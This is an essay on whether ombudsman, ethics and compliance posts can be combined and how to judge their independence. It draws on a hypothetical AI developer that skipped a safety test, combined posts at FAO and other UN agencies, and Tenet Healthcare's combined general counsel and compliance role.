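# Independence of ombudsman, ethics and compliance roles inside AI developers

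## What ombudsmen, ethics officers and compliance officers do, and what makes them independent

Companies that train the most capable AI models employ people to hear staff complaints, advise on ethics, check that the company follows its own safety rules and review models before release. Hospitals, universities, banks and international agencies have had similar posts for decades, mostly under the titles of ombudsman, ethics officer and compliance officer. Because outsiders see little of how an AI developer tests its models, two questions about these posts are important. The first is whether one person can safely hold more than one of them. The second is how independent of management the holder must be for others to have good reason to believe their reports.

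"Ombudsman" comes from a Swedish word for a representative. The older kind is a public official who investigates citizens' complaints against government departments. The organizational ombudsman, the kind a company would employ, took shape in the United States during the 1970s and 1980s and does not conduct formal investigations. Job titles are an unreliable guide to these roles. *What Do Organizational Ombuds Do?* (Rowe, Hedeen and Schneider, 2020) notes that some corporations give the name "ombudsman" to compliance officers or customer-complaints staff. Comparing how each office handles the same piece of information is a more reliable way to tell the roles apart.

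### The skipped test

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer asks for a private conversation. The company's rules require a dangerous-capability test before every release, to check whether the model could help someone do great harm, such as by designing a biological weapon. The engineer's team skipped the test to meet a launch date, and the public is already using the model. The engineer is afraid of the team's manager.

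An organizational ombudsman hears concerns in confidence and off the record, helps people find options, and does not investigate or decide. The ombudsman would explain the rules to the engineer and go through the available routes, from a talk with the manager to a formal report. Rowe and colleagues describe one option that suits this case well, the "generic approach", in which the ombudsman asks management to communicate or enforce a rule across the whole organization. Here, the ombudsman could ask the head of research to confirm that every released model has a complete set of test results. The request would not name the engineer, but in a team of six it may still point to the source. The ombudsman keeps no permanent record and destroys any notes. The ombudsman acts only with the engineer's permission or in a way that protects the engineer's identity, and may decline to act even with permission.

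The main exception to an ombudsman's confidentiality is an imminent risk of serious harm, and it is hard to say whether a skipped safety test qualifies. In a best-practice guide, the International Ombuds Association (IOA, 2009) advised ombudsmen to read the exception as narrowly as possible and gave a risk to human life as the example. On that reading, the ombudsman would keep a skipped test confidential, because without the result nobody knows whether the model could cause serious harm. The IOA's *An Overview of Ombuds Confidentiality* (2023) allows a broader reading, in which a defense laboratory may count threats to national security and a corporation may count risks to sensitive proprietary information. An AI developer could likewise list skipped safety tests in its ombudsman's charter, the document that sets up the office. It could also list trade secrets, and then confidentiality might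 not cover an engineer who talked of taking test records to a regulator.

An ethics officer advises staff on right conduct, runs training and conflict-of-interest disclosure, and often handles requests for protection from retaliation. The officer could give the engineer advice with some authority on whether the code of conduct requires a report, who should receive it, and what protection follows. But the conversation would be less private. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, what a federal employee tells an agency ethics official has no attorney-client privilege, and the official must report any information about a violation of the federal criminal code. Prosecutors may, however, consider the employee's good-faith reliance on the official's advice when they choose which cases to bring. Those rules bind government agencies. At a private developer, company policy largely determines how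 much an ethics officer may keep confidential, so the engineer would do well to ask before disclosing anything.

A compliance officer checks that the organization follows the law and its own rules, records breaches and makes sure someone investigates them. The officer treats the engineer's account as a report of a breach, logs it, opens an investigation or passes it to someone who can, and reports the result upward. The engineer cannot withdraw the account afterward. A careful officer will limit how many people learn the engineer's name but cannot promise to keep it secret. Internal audit, which tests risk controls and reports to the board, starts its reviews without waiting for a complaint.

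### Notice

These differences rest on the legal idea of notice, which is knowledge that the law treats as the organization's own, so that the organization may have to act. The idea comes from the law of agency, which governs when one person's acts and knowledge bind another. Rowe and MacAllister (2025), in *The Unique—and Effective—Quartet of Standards of Practice of Organizational Ombuds*, explain that if someone's post carries authority and direct responsibility to respond to a claim, a court may treat telling that person as telling the organization. Once the engineer has told the compliance officer about the skipped test, the law probably treats the developer as knowing about it, and a court or regulator can later ask what the developer did after that.

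Telling an ombudsman is not supposed to have this effect, but the IOA attaches conditions. The program must stand outside the normal reporting structure, "including any collateral job roles", have no decision-making authority, and advertise itself as a confidential resource with no duty to report. An ombudsman's second job can violate the first condition and, depending on the job, the other two.

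Even a well-designed ombudsman program has less legal protection than its users may assume. As of 2023, no US state had a law expressly shielding organizational ombudsmen from having to disclose what they hear, and courts weighed the value of confidentiality against the need for evidence case by case. In *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas* (1997), a federal appeals court recognized no privilege for a program that the company had already closed and did not vigorously defend. In California, home to several of the largest AI developers, a 2017 ruling placed the burden on whoever asserts the privacy. The American Bar Association's *Resolution 503* (2026) offers states a model act under which nobody could compel an ombudsman to disclose confidential information, subject to a few exceptions. The act would apply only in states that enact it, and the bar association and the IOA have formed a joint taskforce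 to plan the lobbying for it.

Staying off the record also means the engineer cannot cite the talk with the ombudsman as proof that managers knew, and a company that nobody has told can truthfully deny knowing. Under the 2009 guide, an ombudsman may put the organization on notice by giving specific facts to the right recipient for that purpose. The engineer's earlier conversation with the ombudsman stays confidential and does not count as notice. The IOA still preferred that the organization hear an allegation directly from the complainant or a witness.

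### The four standards and the rule on other jobs

The association builds the ombudsman's role on four standards, which the IOA (2026) set out beside proposed new wording in January:

- **Independence.** The ombudsman is independent "in appearance, purpose, practice and decision-making" and reports to the highest authority possible.
- **Impartiality.** The ombudsman has no personal interest in how a matter ends and promotes fair processes without advocating for anyone.
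- **Confidentiality.** The ombudsman protects the identity of people who seek help and what they say, and nobody else can waive that protection.
- **Informality.** The ombudsman makes no business or policy decisions, judges no disputes, takes no part in discipline and conducts no formal investigations.

Rowe and MacAllister argue that each standard fails without the other three. An ombudsman who made management decisions would need to keep records, managers could reasonably ask to see them, and confidentiality would be lost. Rowe and MacAllister are advocates for the profession and rely on reasoning rather than data, but their reasoning about records is hard to fault, because people can demand to see a file if it exists.

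The ombudsman profession has loosened its wording on second jobs over the years. An early code, The Ombudsman Association's *Ethical Standards*, gave compliance officer as an example of a function that ombudsmen do not take on. The 2009 guide recommended a single position where possible. Under the IOA's current standard 2.3, the ombudsman "holds no other position that compromises, or could be reasonably perceived as compromising," the ombudsman's independence. The next sentence allows other duties that do not interfere with the ombudsman's work, and the ombudsman must make clear which role they are acting in. Separate IOA guidance for people in dual roles rules out compliance as the second job.

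The January 2026 proposal kept the sentence about interference but dropped the one about holding no other position. A similar prohibition appears in IOA's *DRAFT Compendium Document* (2026), which is nonbinding commentary. The final draft of the standards followed in June. According to Ombuds Blog's *IOA Seeks Feedback on Final Draft of Standards of Practice* (2026), the draft no longer lets organizations adopt only some of the standards, and it expressly lists disclosure required by law as an exception to confidentiality. By late November, the association had not announced on its blog that it had adopted the draft.

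### One person in two posts

Suppose the developer makes its compliance officer the ombudsman as well, to save a salary. On Monday an engineer, promised confidentiality, tells the officer that a test was skipped. On Thursday the officer has to sign a statement that the release met the company's safety rules. Signing would put a falsehood on record. If the officer refuses, or suddenly asks for the test logs, the manager would realize that one of the few people who knew had talked. Opening an investigation based on the conversation would break the promise outright. The officer could let a deputy sign instead, but would have to explain why, and the deputy would sign without knowing about the skipped test.

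Requiring the officer to say which role they are acting in would not resolve this conflict, because the officer would still know what the engineer said. The company is also exposed, because a court might find that it had notice on Monday, whatever the officer promised. In its comments on the model act, the American Bar Association concludes that a compliance officer's duties would make it "nearly impossible to maintain adequate independence" as an ombudsman.

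Combining the roles of ombudsman and ethics officer is less clearly a conflict. Those comments list compliance officers and Title IX officers (who handle sex-discrimination complaints in education) as clear conflicts, but do not mention ethics officers. The reasons given concern whether the second role receives notice, has to report, makes policy, judges disputes, takes part in discipline or investigates. An ethics officer who only trains and counsels does little of this, but one who rules on requests for protection from retaliation does more. If the engineer's manager had also confided in the ombudsman, someone holding both roles would later have to judge the engineer's retaliation claim while keeping what the manager said confidential. Advice the ethics officer gave earlier can also cause trouble, as when the manager asked in the spring whether the test could wait and got a qualified yes.

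One person can be both ethics officer and compliance officer without breaking a promise of confidentiality, since both roles can work on the record. But staff will probably stop asking that person whether something is allowed, because their adviser is also the investigator. Giving an ombudsman, ethics officer or compliance officer a management job as well creates a more obvious conflict of interest. For example, someone responsible for meeting a launch date might have to investigate whether that date caused a breach.

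### Five questions for checking independence

Every organization describes such officers as independent. The description is checkable, for all three roles, with five questions about the arrangements around the post.

1. **Who appoints the officer, and who can remove the officer?** In 2009 the IOA recommended a fixed, renewable term, or else removal only for neglect of duty, misconduct or medical incapacity, after a fair process. Neither its current standards nor the bar association's model act contains such a rule. An ombudsman could meet both in full and still serve at the chief executive's pleasure.

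2. **Who receives the officer's findings?** The "highest authority possible" sounds strong, but the IOA gives a chief executive or university president as examples. That is little help if the chief executive ordered the launch. The 2009 guide added direct access to the board of directors, who can replace the chief executive.

3. **What other duties does the officer have?** Committee seats count here as well as second titles. Under the model act an ombudsman may join a working group only as an adviser, without a vote. An officer who voted for a release will find it awkward to report later that the release broke the rules.

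4. **Who sets the officer's pay, budget and term?** The standards let an ombudsman manage the office's budget, which is not the same as deciding its size. In its draft commentary the IOA accepts that other offices may approve the budget and carry out the ombudsman's annual evaluation, while encouraging the ombudsman to keep records in case of retaliation. Shares are a further difficulty at a technology company. An officer paid partly in stock gains when a launch goes well, which sits badly with the standard of having no personal interest in the outcome.

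5. **What may the officer see and publish?** An ombudsman needs access to people and to general information such as staff turnover. A compliance officer checking the engineer's account needs the raw test records. Ombudsmen may share trends and data in a form that identifies nobody, but the role produces no formal finding that a particular release broke the rules, so there is none to publish.

### The case against separate officers

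Keeping an ombudsman's office separate from the rest of the organization costs money. The 2009 guide called for private space, dedicated support staff, record systems outside the organization's own network and a budget for outside lawyers. A developer with a few hundred employees may reasonably be reluctant to spend this much on an office that makes no decisions. IOA's *Unpacking the Revised SOPs*, a set of slides on the current standards, does not recommend part-time ombudsmen with other duties but accepts them where circumstances make a dedicated office less sensible.

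Officers who are more distant from the work also know less about it. An ombudsman who has never evaluated a model may not know whether a skipped test was crucial or nearly duplicated another, or what to ask the head of research. A researcher who takes complaints part-time would know these things. A compliance officer who sits in launch meetings can see that a test is about to be skipped before anyone has to complain.

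Executives may also ignore an ombudsman. Rowe and MacAllister recall that Howard Gadlin, an ombudsman, worried that the word "informality" might suggest weakness in the face of injustice. They reply that an ombudsman with no formal power keeps everyone's trust and has other sources of influence. But executives can hear an ombudsman describe a pattern of skipped tests and do nothing, and if the ombudsman has not deliberately given the company notice of the problem, it may be hard to show afterwards that they were warned. A manager who can delay a launch is harder to ignore, which is probably the best argument for giving a safety role to someone inside the line of command.

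The ombudsman's promise not to act without permission raises a different problem when the danger falls on people outside the company, who have no say in whether a frightened engineer gives that permission. Ombudsmen answer that staff who cannot raise a concern in confidence may never raise it at all. That is plausible, but much of the evidence about what ombudsmen do comes from ombudsmen. Rowe and colleagues relied on ombudsmen's anonymous survey answers and on discussions with them, which cannot show how many concerns would otherwise have stayed hidden. If an AI developer had only an ombudsman, discovering a skipped test would depend on one person's willingness to speak up. A compliance officer with access to the test records could find the gap without the engineer.

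## Combined ombudsman and ethics posts in United Nations agencies

The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the United Nations agency that works against hunger, had one person serving as both ombudsman and ethics officer for years. Its outside advisers objected, and in 2019 it split the post in two. This dealt with the conflict between the two jobs but left another weakness, because management still decided every two years whether to keep each officer.

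Much of the evidence comes from the Joint Inspection Unit, a small body that reviews how 28 UN organizations manage themselves. Its inspectors work from documents, questionnaires and interviews. They can recommend changes but cannot order them.

### One officer in the Legal Office

According to Fernández Opazo, Chernikov and Hunte (2023), in *Review of management and administration in the Food and Agriculture Organization*, FAO opened an ethics office in 2009 and appointed an ethics committee in 2012. In 2014 it created a single post for ethics and ombudsman work in its Legal Office, at D-1, the UN's junior director grade. The inspectors thought the post had strengthened both roles. Roscher (2025), in *Review of the Ombudsman and Mediation function in the United Nations system*, dates the combined post to December 2009. Both accounts can be right if one person did both jobs from 2009 and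 FAO raised the post's grade and moved it into the Legal Office in 2014.

Placing the ombudsman in the Legal Office would have been a problem even if the officer had had no ethics duties. An organization's lawyers normally defend it against employees' claims, so an employee considering a claim had to confide in someone who worked alongside the lawyers likely to oppose it.

FAO has an Audit Committee of five outside experts, who advise the Director-General (the head of the agency) and the member states' Finance Committee. The committee's report on 2018 (FAO, 2019) describes an officer who ran ethics training, briefed the heads of country offices and served as the agency's contact for its policy on sexual exploitation and abuse. In the same document, management reported that the ethics office referred cases to the Inspector General, whose staff audit and investigate, and that investigators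 shared examples for its training courses. An ethics officer probably should do all of this, but the same person was also the ombudsman, so anyone who came for an off-the-record talk was talking to someone who regularly passed cases to investigators.

### The Audit Committee's objections

In its report for 2016, the Audit Committee first asked FAO to review the combined post. By its report for 2018, it was recommending that FAO separate the two roles. The committee argued that they have different responsibilities, require different skills and follow different standards, and that combining them creates an inherent conflict of interest. It said the officer's presentation at one of its meetings had "clearly demonstrated" this conflict, and that it knew of "several cases" in which the two functions had conflicted.

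Those cases would be the best evidence in the dispute, but almost nothing about them is public. The committee did not publish how many there were, when they happened, which duties conflicted, who noticed, whether anyone was harmed or what FAO did afterward. Confidentiality explains why it named nobody, but does not really explain why it left out even the type of conflict. The committee's members were independent of management and could question the officer directly, so their judgment deserves some weight. But an outsider cannot tell whether a "case" was a broken confidence or an awkward overlap that the officer noticed and handled well.

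Requests for protection from retaliation are a weaker explanation at FAO than they would be at most agencies. *Review of whistle-blower policies and practices in United Nations system organizations* (Cronin and Afifi, 2018) found that FAO was one of only two organizations that did not formally route retaliation complaints through the ethics office. Only three complainants raised retaliation at FAO in 2018.

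The Audit Committee saw "potential high risks" in a different duty, that of making the same officer the contact for the policy on sexual exploitation and abuse. It gave no example, but a conflict could arise if an employee told the ombudsman in confidence that a colleague had abused a villager, and was too frightened to take the matter further. An ombudsman would normally wait for the employee's permission to act, while the contact for the policy would be expected to make sure that the agency dealt with the abuse. An officer who held both roles would have both obligations after a single confidential conversation.

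The committee also complained that the ethics office had too few people. In 2018 the office held only 11 of its 15 planned video training sessions because it lacked time for the rest. The Director-General responded to this complaint in a letter of February 6, 2019, telling the committee's chair that management intended to propose separating the roles "in light of the workload of the current incumbent." The letter, as FAO quoted it, did not mention conflict of interest.

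The reason for separating the posts matters in practice. A deputy or a larger budget would solve a workload problem, and a later Director-General could merge the posts again in a quiet year. But extra staff under the same head do not help if the problem is that one person knows things in one role that they must not use in the other. FAO separated the posts, as the committee wanted, but did not publicly accept the committee's argument. The FAO Council, which governs the agency between full meetings of its member states, endorsed the separation in April 2019. The new ombudsman's office opened in March 2020, roughly three years after the committee first raised the matter.

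### Two officers on two-year contracts

When the inspectors visited FAO in 2023, they called the separation of the ombudsman and ethics posts an improvement. They also found that both heads were graded P-5, one grade below the old combined post, and had two-year contracts, while other organizations usually gave five years. Both heads said they were acting independently at the time. Fernández Opazo and colleagues accepted this but saw no guarantee that it would last, because the two heads depended entirely on FAO's management to keep their jobs.

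Suppose an ombudsman with four months left on a two-year contract notices that a large share of complaints concern one senior manager, a close ally of the Director-General. The job requires telling the Director-General about the pattern. Management can then let the contract lapse without giving a reason, so a rule against unfair dismissal would be little help. The ombudsman may well speak up anyway, but employees deciding whether to confide have grounds for doubt if they know when the contract ends. Over five years, this pressure would arise twice under two-year contracts, at the end of the second and fourth years, and once under a five-year contract.

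The inspectors distinguish a term limit, which caps the total time an officer may serve, from a full-term contract, which guarantees that the officer can serve all of it. The limit prevents an officer from staying on indefinitely at the chief's discretion. An agency can announce a five-year term but issue it as a series of shorter contracts, which don't guarantee the officer the full five years. The inspectors also want a ban on later jobs in the same agency, because an officer who hopes for a promotion there has a reason to please the people who could grant it. FAO was far from the only agency with such gaps. In 2018, Cronin and Afifi reported that 45 percent of ethics officers in the UN system had no term limit, compared with fewer than 20 percent of ombudsmen.

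Separating duties reduces an officer's conflicts of interest, but it can also leave the officer with little involvement in important decisions. In 2022 FAO moved the contact role for sexual exploitation and abuse to its Office of Emergencies and Resilience. This removed a duty that had worried the Audit Committee, but the inspectors disliked the result. FAO's risk plan for 2023 listed breaches of ethical standards as a major risk but did not mention the ethics office.

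The claim that splitting the office in two restored staff confidence at FAO is plausible but untested, because staff were not surveyed both before and after the split. FAO's performance indicators for the two offices counted activities such as training courses and reviews finished on time. The inspectors wanted measures of results instead, such as regular surveys on whether people felt able to speak up.

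### What FAO did next

The inspectors asked the Director-General to bring both heads' contracts into line with best practice by the end of 2024. They gathered evidence for the 2025 review between July 2024 and February 2025. In that review, Roscher found that FAO was still splitting the ombudsman's term into several consecutive contracts, in addition to an initial probation period. The agencies for civil aviation, labor and health did the same. Roscher called the practice a serious impediment to independence. The review concerned ombudsmen, so it does not show whether FAO's head of ethics had received a longer contract.

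The shorter official edition of Roscher (2025) recommends that all agencies give newly appointed ombudsmen a contract for the full term "with immediate effect." It also records that FAO assessed its ombudsman through the ordinary staff appraisal system, in which supervisors or senior leaders rate the person who may have to bring them bad news. The Director-General alone could dismiss the ombudsman. FAO published the ombudsman's annual report on its website but, unlike the World Food Programme and the World Health Organization, did not present it to the member states.

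FAO made progress in other ways. It wrote terms of reference for the office in 2021, and staff representatives now take part in choosing the ombudsman. In 2023 it hired four consultants to cover its regions and trained 150 employees to help colleagues raise concerns. But if the post was split because of workload, the problem remained, since FAO had one staff ombudsman for 15,639 personnel. The inspectors' rough benchmark, from 2015, is that an organization with about 2,500 staff should consider a full-time ombudsman.

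### Agencies that say they cannot afford two posts

The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) took in about $2.4 billion in 2023 and could afford separate ombudsman and ethics officers. Some UN agencies have so few staff that two full-time posts would be a large expense. *Review of the ethics function in the United Nations system* (Roscher, 2021) describes how the smallest agencies covered ethics.

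| Agency | Personnel in 2019 | Who did the ethics work |
|---|---|---|
| World Tourism Organization | 150 | An official in the department for ethics, culture and social responsibility, for 10 percent of working time |
| Universal Postal Union | 269 | A private company |
| International Maritime Organization | 301 | The head of internal oversight, for about 20 percent of working time |
| World Meteorological Organization | 408 | An officer shared with the telecommunication agency, for 20 percent of the post |
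| International Telecommunication Union | 1,040 | The same shared officer, for 80 percent of the post |

The tourism agency's officer had ten percent of a post, or half a day a week, for the role. The inspector thought this was clearly insufficient and left the officer only reacting to whatever came in. The maritime agency had a further problem because its ethics adviser was also in charge of audits and investigations. An employee unsure whether an old expense claim had been proper would have had to ask the person who might investigate it. Roscher argued that combining the two roles blurs the line between ethics work, which mainly tries to prevent misconduct, and oversight, which mainly corrects it.

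Small budgets explain only some of the part-time arrangements. The International Labour Organization, a large agency, had a specialist in equality and non-discrimination spend a quarter of their time on ethics duties before its governing body approved a full-time post from 2022.

Sharing an officer avoids combining roles in principle, because the officer does one kind of work for two employers and has no management job at either. In practice, the arrangement between the telecommunication and weather agencies was under-resourced. In 2021 the weather agency had over a quarter of the two agencies' joint workforce but paid for a fifth of the post. Neither agency set aside money for travel, a hotline or a case-tracking system. The telecommunication agency also still assigned investigations to its ethics function, which the inspector urged it to stop, so sharing the post had not prevented conflicting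 duties. According to the later review, the weather agency buys a package of services from the UN Secretariat, including the Secretariat's ethics office and ombudsman.

The postal agency belonged to the sharing arrangement until 2014, when its governing body chose a private company instead. In 2019 the agency paid 30,000 Swiss francs for ethics services and another 24,000 for the running of its financial disclosure program. The inspector described the provider's activities as minimal and found that private companies knew little about how UN ethics offices work. The agency also hires its ombudsman from outside, and the 2025 review faulted it for having its human resources directorate supervise the contract. An outside ombudsman who answers to human resources is no more independent than an internal one, and many of the complaints an ombudsman hears are about human resources decisions.

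Getting the service from another UN body solves the problem of expertise but can create others. UN-Women, the agency for gender equality, had 2,862 personnel in 2019 and relied on the UN Secretariat's ethics office. Most of the service was free and was provided without a written agreement. UN-Women's oversight committee repeatedly recommended that the agency create its own ethics post, but management cited the budget. Roscher pointed out that a free service gives an agency little incentive to pay for an officer. The UN weather agency has a written agreement for its ombudsman, but the agreement does not require the ombudsman to tell management about recurring problems. Without those reports, employees still have someone to talk to, but the agency loses early warnings, which are much of the reason to have an ombudsman.

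A newer arrangement, in which two agencies share an ombudsman, looks more promising. In November 2024 the telecommunication agency and the World Intellectual Property Organization agreed to split the cost of one ombudsman in Geneva, starting in 2026 for an initial year. Together they had about 2,700 personnel in 2023, close to the benchmark for a full-time post. The ombudsman works under the authority of the UN's central ombudsman office, so neither agency's chief should be able to end the appointment by declining to renew a contract, a protection FAO's ombudsman lacks. AI developers would find this arrangement harder to copy because they compete with one another, and a shared ombudsman would hear about unreleased models at both companies.

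### How the inspectors came to reject combined posts

The inspectors' 2010 standard called for a full-time head of ethics, but allowed a smaller organization to give the officer a second function. The 2018 review of whistle-blower policies was much stricter. Cronin and Afifi named four ethics officers who held other jobs: FAO's was also ombudsman, the labor agency's worked on gender equality, the maritime agency's headed oversight, and the industrial development agency's coordinated security. They called for a re-examination of all four posts. Elsewhere in the review, they wrote that such an arrangement "should be avoided at all costs," a passage Roscher later quoted.

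In 2021 Roscher rewrote the standard accordingly. Under the new standard, a small agency should share an ethics officer with another UN organization or use another organization's ethics office, and every combined arrangement should end. The 2025 review took the same approach to ombudsmen, advising the tourism agency to stop using a human resources employee for informal conflict resolution. It praised the civil aviation agency for replacing a part-time ombudsman, who also worked in conference management, with a full-time one.

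The subject of the 2018 review probably contributed to the change. Cronin and Afifi were examining what happens to people who report wrongdoing, rather than what an agency can afford, as a review of budgets or management would. They interviewed 17 people who had reported wrongdoing. In their survey of UN staff, 12.8 percent of those who had reported misconduct or taken part in an oversight activity said they had suffered retaliation. Only 40 percent of that group reported the retaliation, and about a quarter of those who did went to an ethics office. People this wary may be put off by any doubt about whom an officer works for. But none of these figures isolates the effect of a combined post. The inspectors based their case against combining posts on reasoning about conflicts and on what people told them in interviews, and they wrote cautiously that dual roles "could potentially" leave staff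 vulnerable. The advice to end combined posts was an informal suggestion in a 2021 review, not one of its four formal recommendations.

The agencies mostly reply that they have too few staff, too little money or too few disputes to justify more. The maritime agency, which makes this argument best, told the inspectors that having its own ombudsman was neither necessary nor feasible because it had seen no more than four formal appeals in five years. The tribunal that hears staff disputes for many UN agencies charges $20,000 a case, so even if all four appeals had reached it, the fees would have totaled $80,000, much less than a professional's salary over five years. A low count can also mean that employees see no point in appealing, but that possibility does not show that an agency of about 300 people needs a full-time ombudsman. The inspectors do not claim that it does, and say it could pay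 for part of the time of another organization's ombudsman.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has a less convincing case for not having an ombudsman. It explored sharing one but judged this unfeasible, citing limited money and staff. It then assigned informal conflict resolution to a human resources unit with five full-time posts. Roscher could not see why an agency that could pay for those posts could not pay for an ombudsman. The unit's staff also cannot promise confidentiality, because the tribunal may call them to disclose what they have heard.

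Lack of money has become a more credible justification since then, because UN organizations went through a financial crisis in 2025. The refugee agency closed three of its regional ombudsman posts that October and lowered the grade of its chief ombudsman. The board of UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, supports creating an ombudsman's office, but the agency may not find the funds.

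UNESCO is also the case hardest to reconcile with the inspectors' view, because its ethics office already does an ombudsman's work. The office's formal duties include informal conflict resolution, especially over harassment, and the head of ethics handles around 300 such cases a year. UNESCO also has a panel of four retired employees who mediate as volunteers, and they dealt with 38 cases in 2023. People would probably avoid the ethics office if combining the roles destroyed their confidence in it, but they continue to use it.

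The inspector objects that the conflict work crowds out the ethics work, and the comparison with the retired mediators is not a fair test in any case. The mediators were not required to have training, and some had worked in human resources, so employees may have picked the better of two poor options. The 300 cases also can't show what employees kept to themselves because they were talking to the ethics officer. They do show that many employees will use a combined office if it is competent and easy to find, which is a point in favor of the small agencies.

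The refugee agency gets some of that convenience while keeping the jobs separate. Its ethics office runs a support desk for employees who do not know where to take a problem. In 2024 the desk referred 47 percent of its cases to the ombudsman. The drawback is that the ethics office hears the first part of each employee's account, so the desk has to refer people elsewhere before they disclose too much.

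### Would the ombudsman profession's safeguards have helped FAO?

The IOA's guidance for ombudsmen who hold a second job is less strict than the inspectors' position. Its one firm rule is that an ombudsman may not hold a second job in compliance or report to a compliance office. As a last resort, a compliance office may house the ombudsman for administrative purposes, provided that a strict separation keeps the ombudsman independent.

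When an ombudsman's other job is outside compliance, the IOA relies on three kinds of safeguard. The ombudsman should disclose the other job, its reporting lines and any duty to report, starting in the first minutes of each conversation. In a sample opening statement, the ombudsman describes the second job and then asks whether the visitor has concerns about it. Where there is a conflict, the ombudsman should offer to step aside and refer the visitor to another ombudsman, "if available." The ombudsman's office should also have its own email address, website, meeting space and confidential database, and nobody else should be able to open the files.

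These measures suit some second jobs. The civil aviation agency's former ombudsman also worked on conference management, which seldom involves decisions about a colleague's career. Most visitors would have no reason to object, and the rare one with a complaint about a conference could go elsewhere. But the tourism agency's human resources employee would have to step aside from a large share of the complaints that people bring to an ombudsman.

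FAO's post might have broken the firm rule. The guidance does not define compliance or mention ethics officers. An ethics officer who only gave advice and taught courses would probably pass. But FAO's ethics program also included a financial disclosure scheme, and the officer was the contact for the policy on sexual exploitation and abuse. Both involve checking that people obey rules. A strict reader would count this as compliance work, in which case FAO could not have kept the post, whatever safeguards it added.

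On a more lenient reading, disclosure would have helped a little. The officer's title already included both jobs, but visitors also needed to know which rules governed the conversation and whether anything in it could reach the Inspector General. Visitors would have learned this from the opening statement, before they said anything sensitive. However, FAO had only one ombudsman, so a visitor who then had concerns would have had no other ombudsman to see.

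Separate records would have done more to protect confidentiality. FAO's Audit Committee had the authority to obtain information directly from the officer, and an ethics office keeps files that auditors may have good reason to read. If notes from confidential talks had been kept in the same files, a legitimate request for the ethics records could have exposed them. A separate database prevents that, though the officer still remembers what was said in those talks.

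Stepping aside is the safeguard that most directly addresses what the officer knows, but it would have been the hardest to use. Suppose an employee tells the ombudsman in confidence that a manager is steering contracts to a relative. A week later the manager asks the same officer, now acting as ethics officer, whether the relative's company needs to appear on a disclosure form. Declining to answer would tip off the manager. The International Ombudsman Association's guidance covers stepping aside from a case brought by someone who consults the ombudsman, but not how to step aside from the ethics role without giving that person away.

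An agreement with the World Food Programme could have eased part of this. The Programme also has its headquarters in Rome and has run a separate ombudsman's office since 2005, which FAO employees with a conflict could have used. FAO does not seem to have been keen on such arrangements. When the inspectors recommended in 2015 that agencies let field staff meet another agency's ombudsman in person, FAO classed the recommendation as not relevant to it.

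The guidance also includes the question of whether a person who spends 10 percent of their time as ombudsman can serve 10,000 people. FAO had more people than that, and its officer was already cancelling training sessions for lack of time. Running two sets of files, opening each meeting with an explanation and finding substitutes would have added to the officer's workload. The guidance doesn't cover how long an ombudsman's contract should run or who may end it, so FAO could have followed all of it and still left its ombudsman waiting for management to approve another two years.

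## One person as compliance chief and general counsel: Tenet Healthcare and Penn State

Many American organizations put their general counsel, the chief lawyer, in charge of compliance as well. The two roles can conflict, because a general counsel defends the organization and tries to limit its liability, while a compliance officer has to report its breaches, sometimes to a regulator. FAO's ombudsman and ethics post had a different problem, because it joined a confidential role to one that works on the record. Neither a general counsel nor a compliance officer has to promise employees secrecy from management.

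In the case of the skipped safety test, a compliance officer would want the test logs and the reasons for skipping it on file, and might recommend telling the authorities. A lawyer who expected a lawsuit would prefer to write little down and might advise, correctly, that no law required disclosure. Each would be doing the job properly. Two people can have this disagreement in front of the chief executive or the board, but if one person holds both jobs, the board may hear only the conclusion and never learn that there was another option.

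### Legal privilege

Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice, even from a court. The related work-product doctrine protects material that lawyers prepare for litigation. Without these protections, companies would probably consult their lawyers less about sensitive problems. The privilege belongs to the company, so management or the board can waive it, but an engineer who reported that a test was never run cannot. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so the engineer could still testify that nobody ran the test. But it can cover a lawyer's report on how that happened, which may be the document a regulator most wants.

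A compliance officer's own report on the test would normally be a business record that a regulator could demand. If the officer is also general counsel, the company can argue that the report was privileged legal advice. But a court may decide that the officer was doing compliance work at the time, and the company then loses a protection it was counting on. The crime-fraud exception also removes the privilege when a client uses a lawyer's help to commit or conceal a crime or fraud. The engineer and the officer therefore can't be sure, when the engineer starts talking, who will eventually read the notes.

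### What Tenet's compliance director certified

These questions came up repeatedly at Tenet Healthcare, then the second-largest hospital chain in the United States. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida in *United States of America v. Sulzbach* (2010), the company, under an earlier name, settled federal fraud charges in 1994 and signed one of the first corporate integrity agreements as part of the settlement. In such an agreement, a health care company promises the government that it will run a compliance program. The company put Christi Sulzbach, its associate general counsel, in charge of the program. In each annual report she had to swear that, to the best of her knowledge and belief, the company was in material compliance with the agreement and with federal program rules.

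The later dispute concerned North Ridge, a Florida hospital that Tenet gained through an acquisition in 1995. The Stark statute bars a hospital from billing Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, for referrals from physicians with whom it has certain financial ties. In February 1997 Tony Bennett, finance chief of the Tenet unit that managed physician practices in Florida, wrote a memo questioning whether some of the physicians' contracts were legal. Sulzbach received the memo, and in March she and outside lawyers met with Bennett. One of the law firms then had a second-year associate review the contracts. Sulzbach decided not to disclose the issue to the government, and she signed the sworn certifications in June 1997 and June 1998.

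She later said she had concluded that the integrity agreement did not oblige her to disclose it. The government answered that nothing in the record showed she had a basis for that belief at the time. Her two jobs also conflicted that spring. Sal Barbera, a former head of the Florida unit, was already suing Tenet, alleging that it had fired him for raising concerns about the same contracts. If she, as compliance director, had told the government that the contracts might be illegal, she would have strengthened a lawsuit that the legal department had to fight.

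Tenet eventually paid $22.5 million over North Ridge. The Department of Justice's *Tenet Healthcare to Pay U.S. $22.5 Million for Improperly Billing Medicare* called it the largest recovery from a single hospital for alleged Stark violations.

### Grassley's objection

By the early 2000s Sulzbach was both general counsel and chief compliance officer. In the fall of 2002 the FBI raided Tenet's hospital in Redding, California, over allegations that two doctors had performed unnecessary heart procedures. Three days later she told investors on a conference call that the hospital believed it had appropriate processes to ensure proper care, and that an independent cardiologist would review the patients' records. A compliance chief might have wanted to wait for that review before giving investors any assurances.

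Tenet hired a consulting firm, Mercer, to carry out the review. When the Senate Finance Committee asked for Mercer's findings in 2003, Tenet's attorneys withheld them as privileged and as work product. Senator Charles Grassley, the committee's chairman, complained in a letter published in the committee's *Grassley Urges Tenet to Provide More Documents to Committee* (2003). He pointed out that another Tenet hospital had given a newspaper a summary of its own Mercer review that July. Companies may claim privilege over one document and release another, but Tenet had announced the Redding review to reassure the public, and the public never saw the result.

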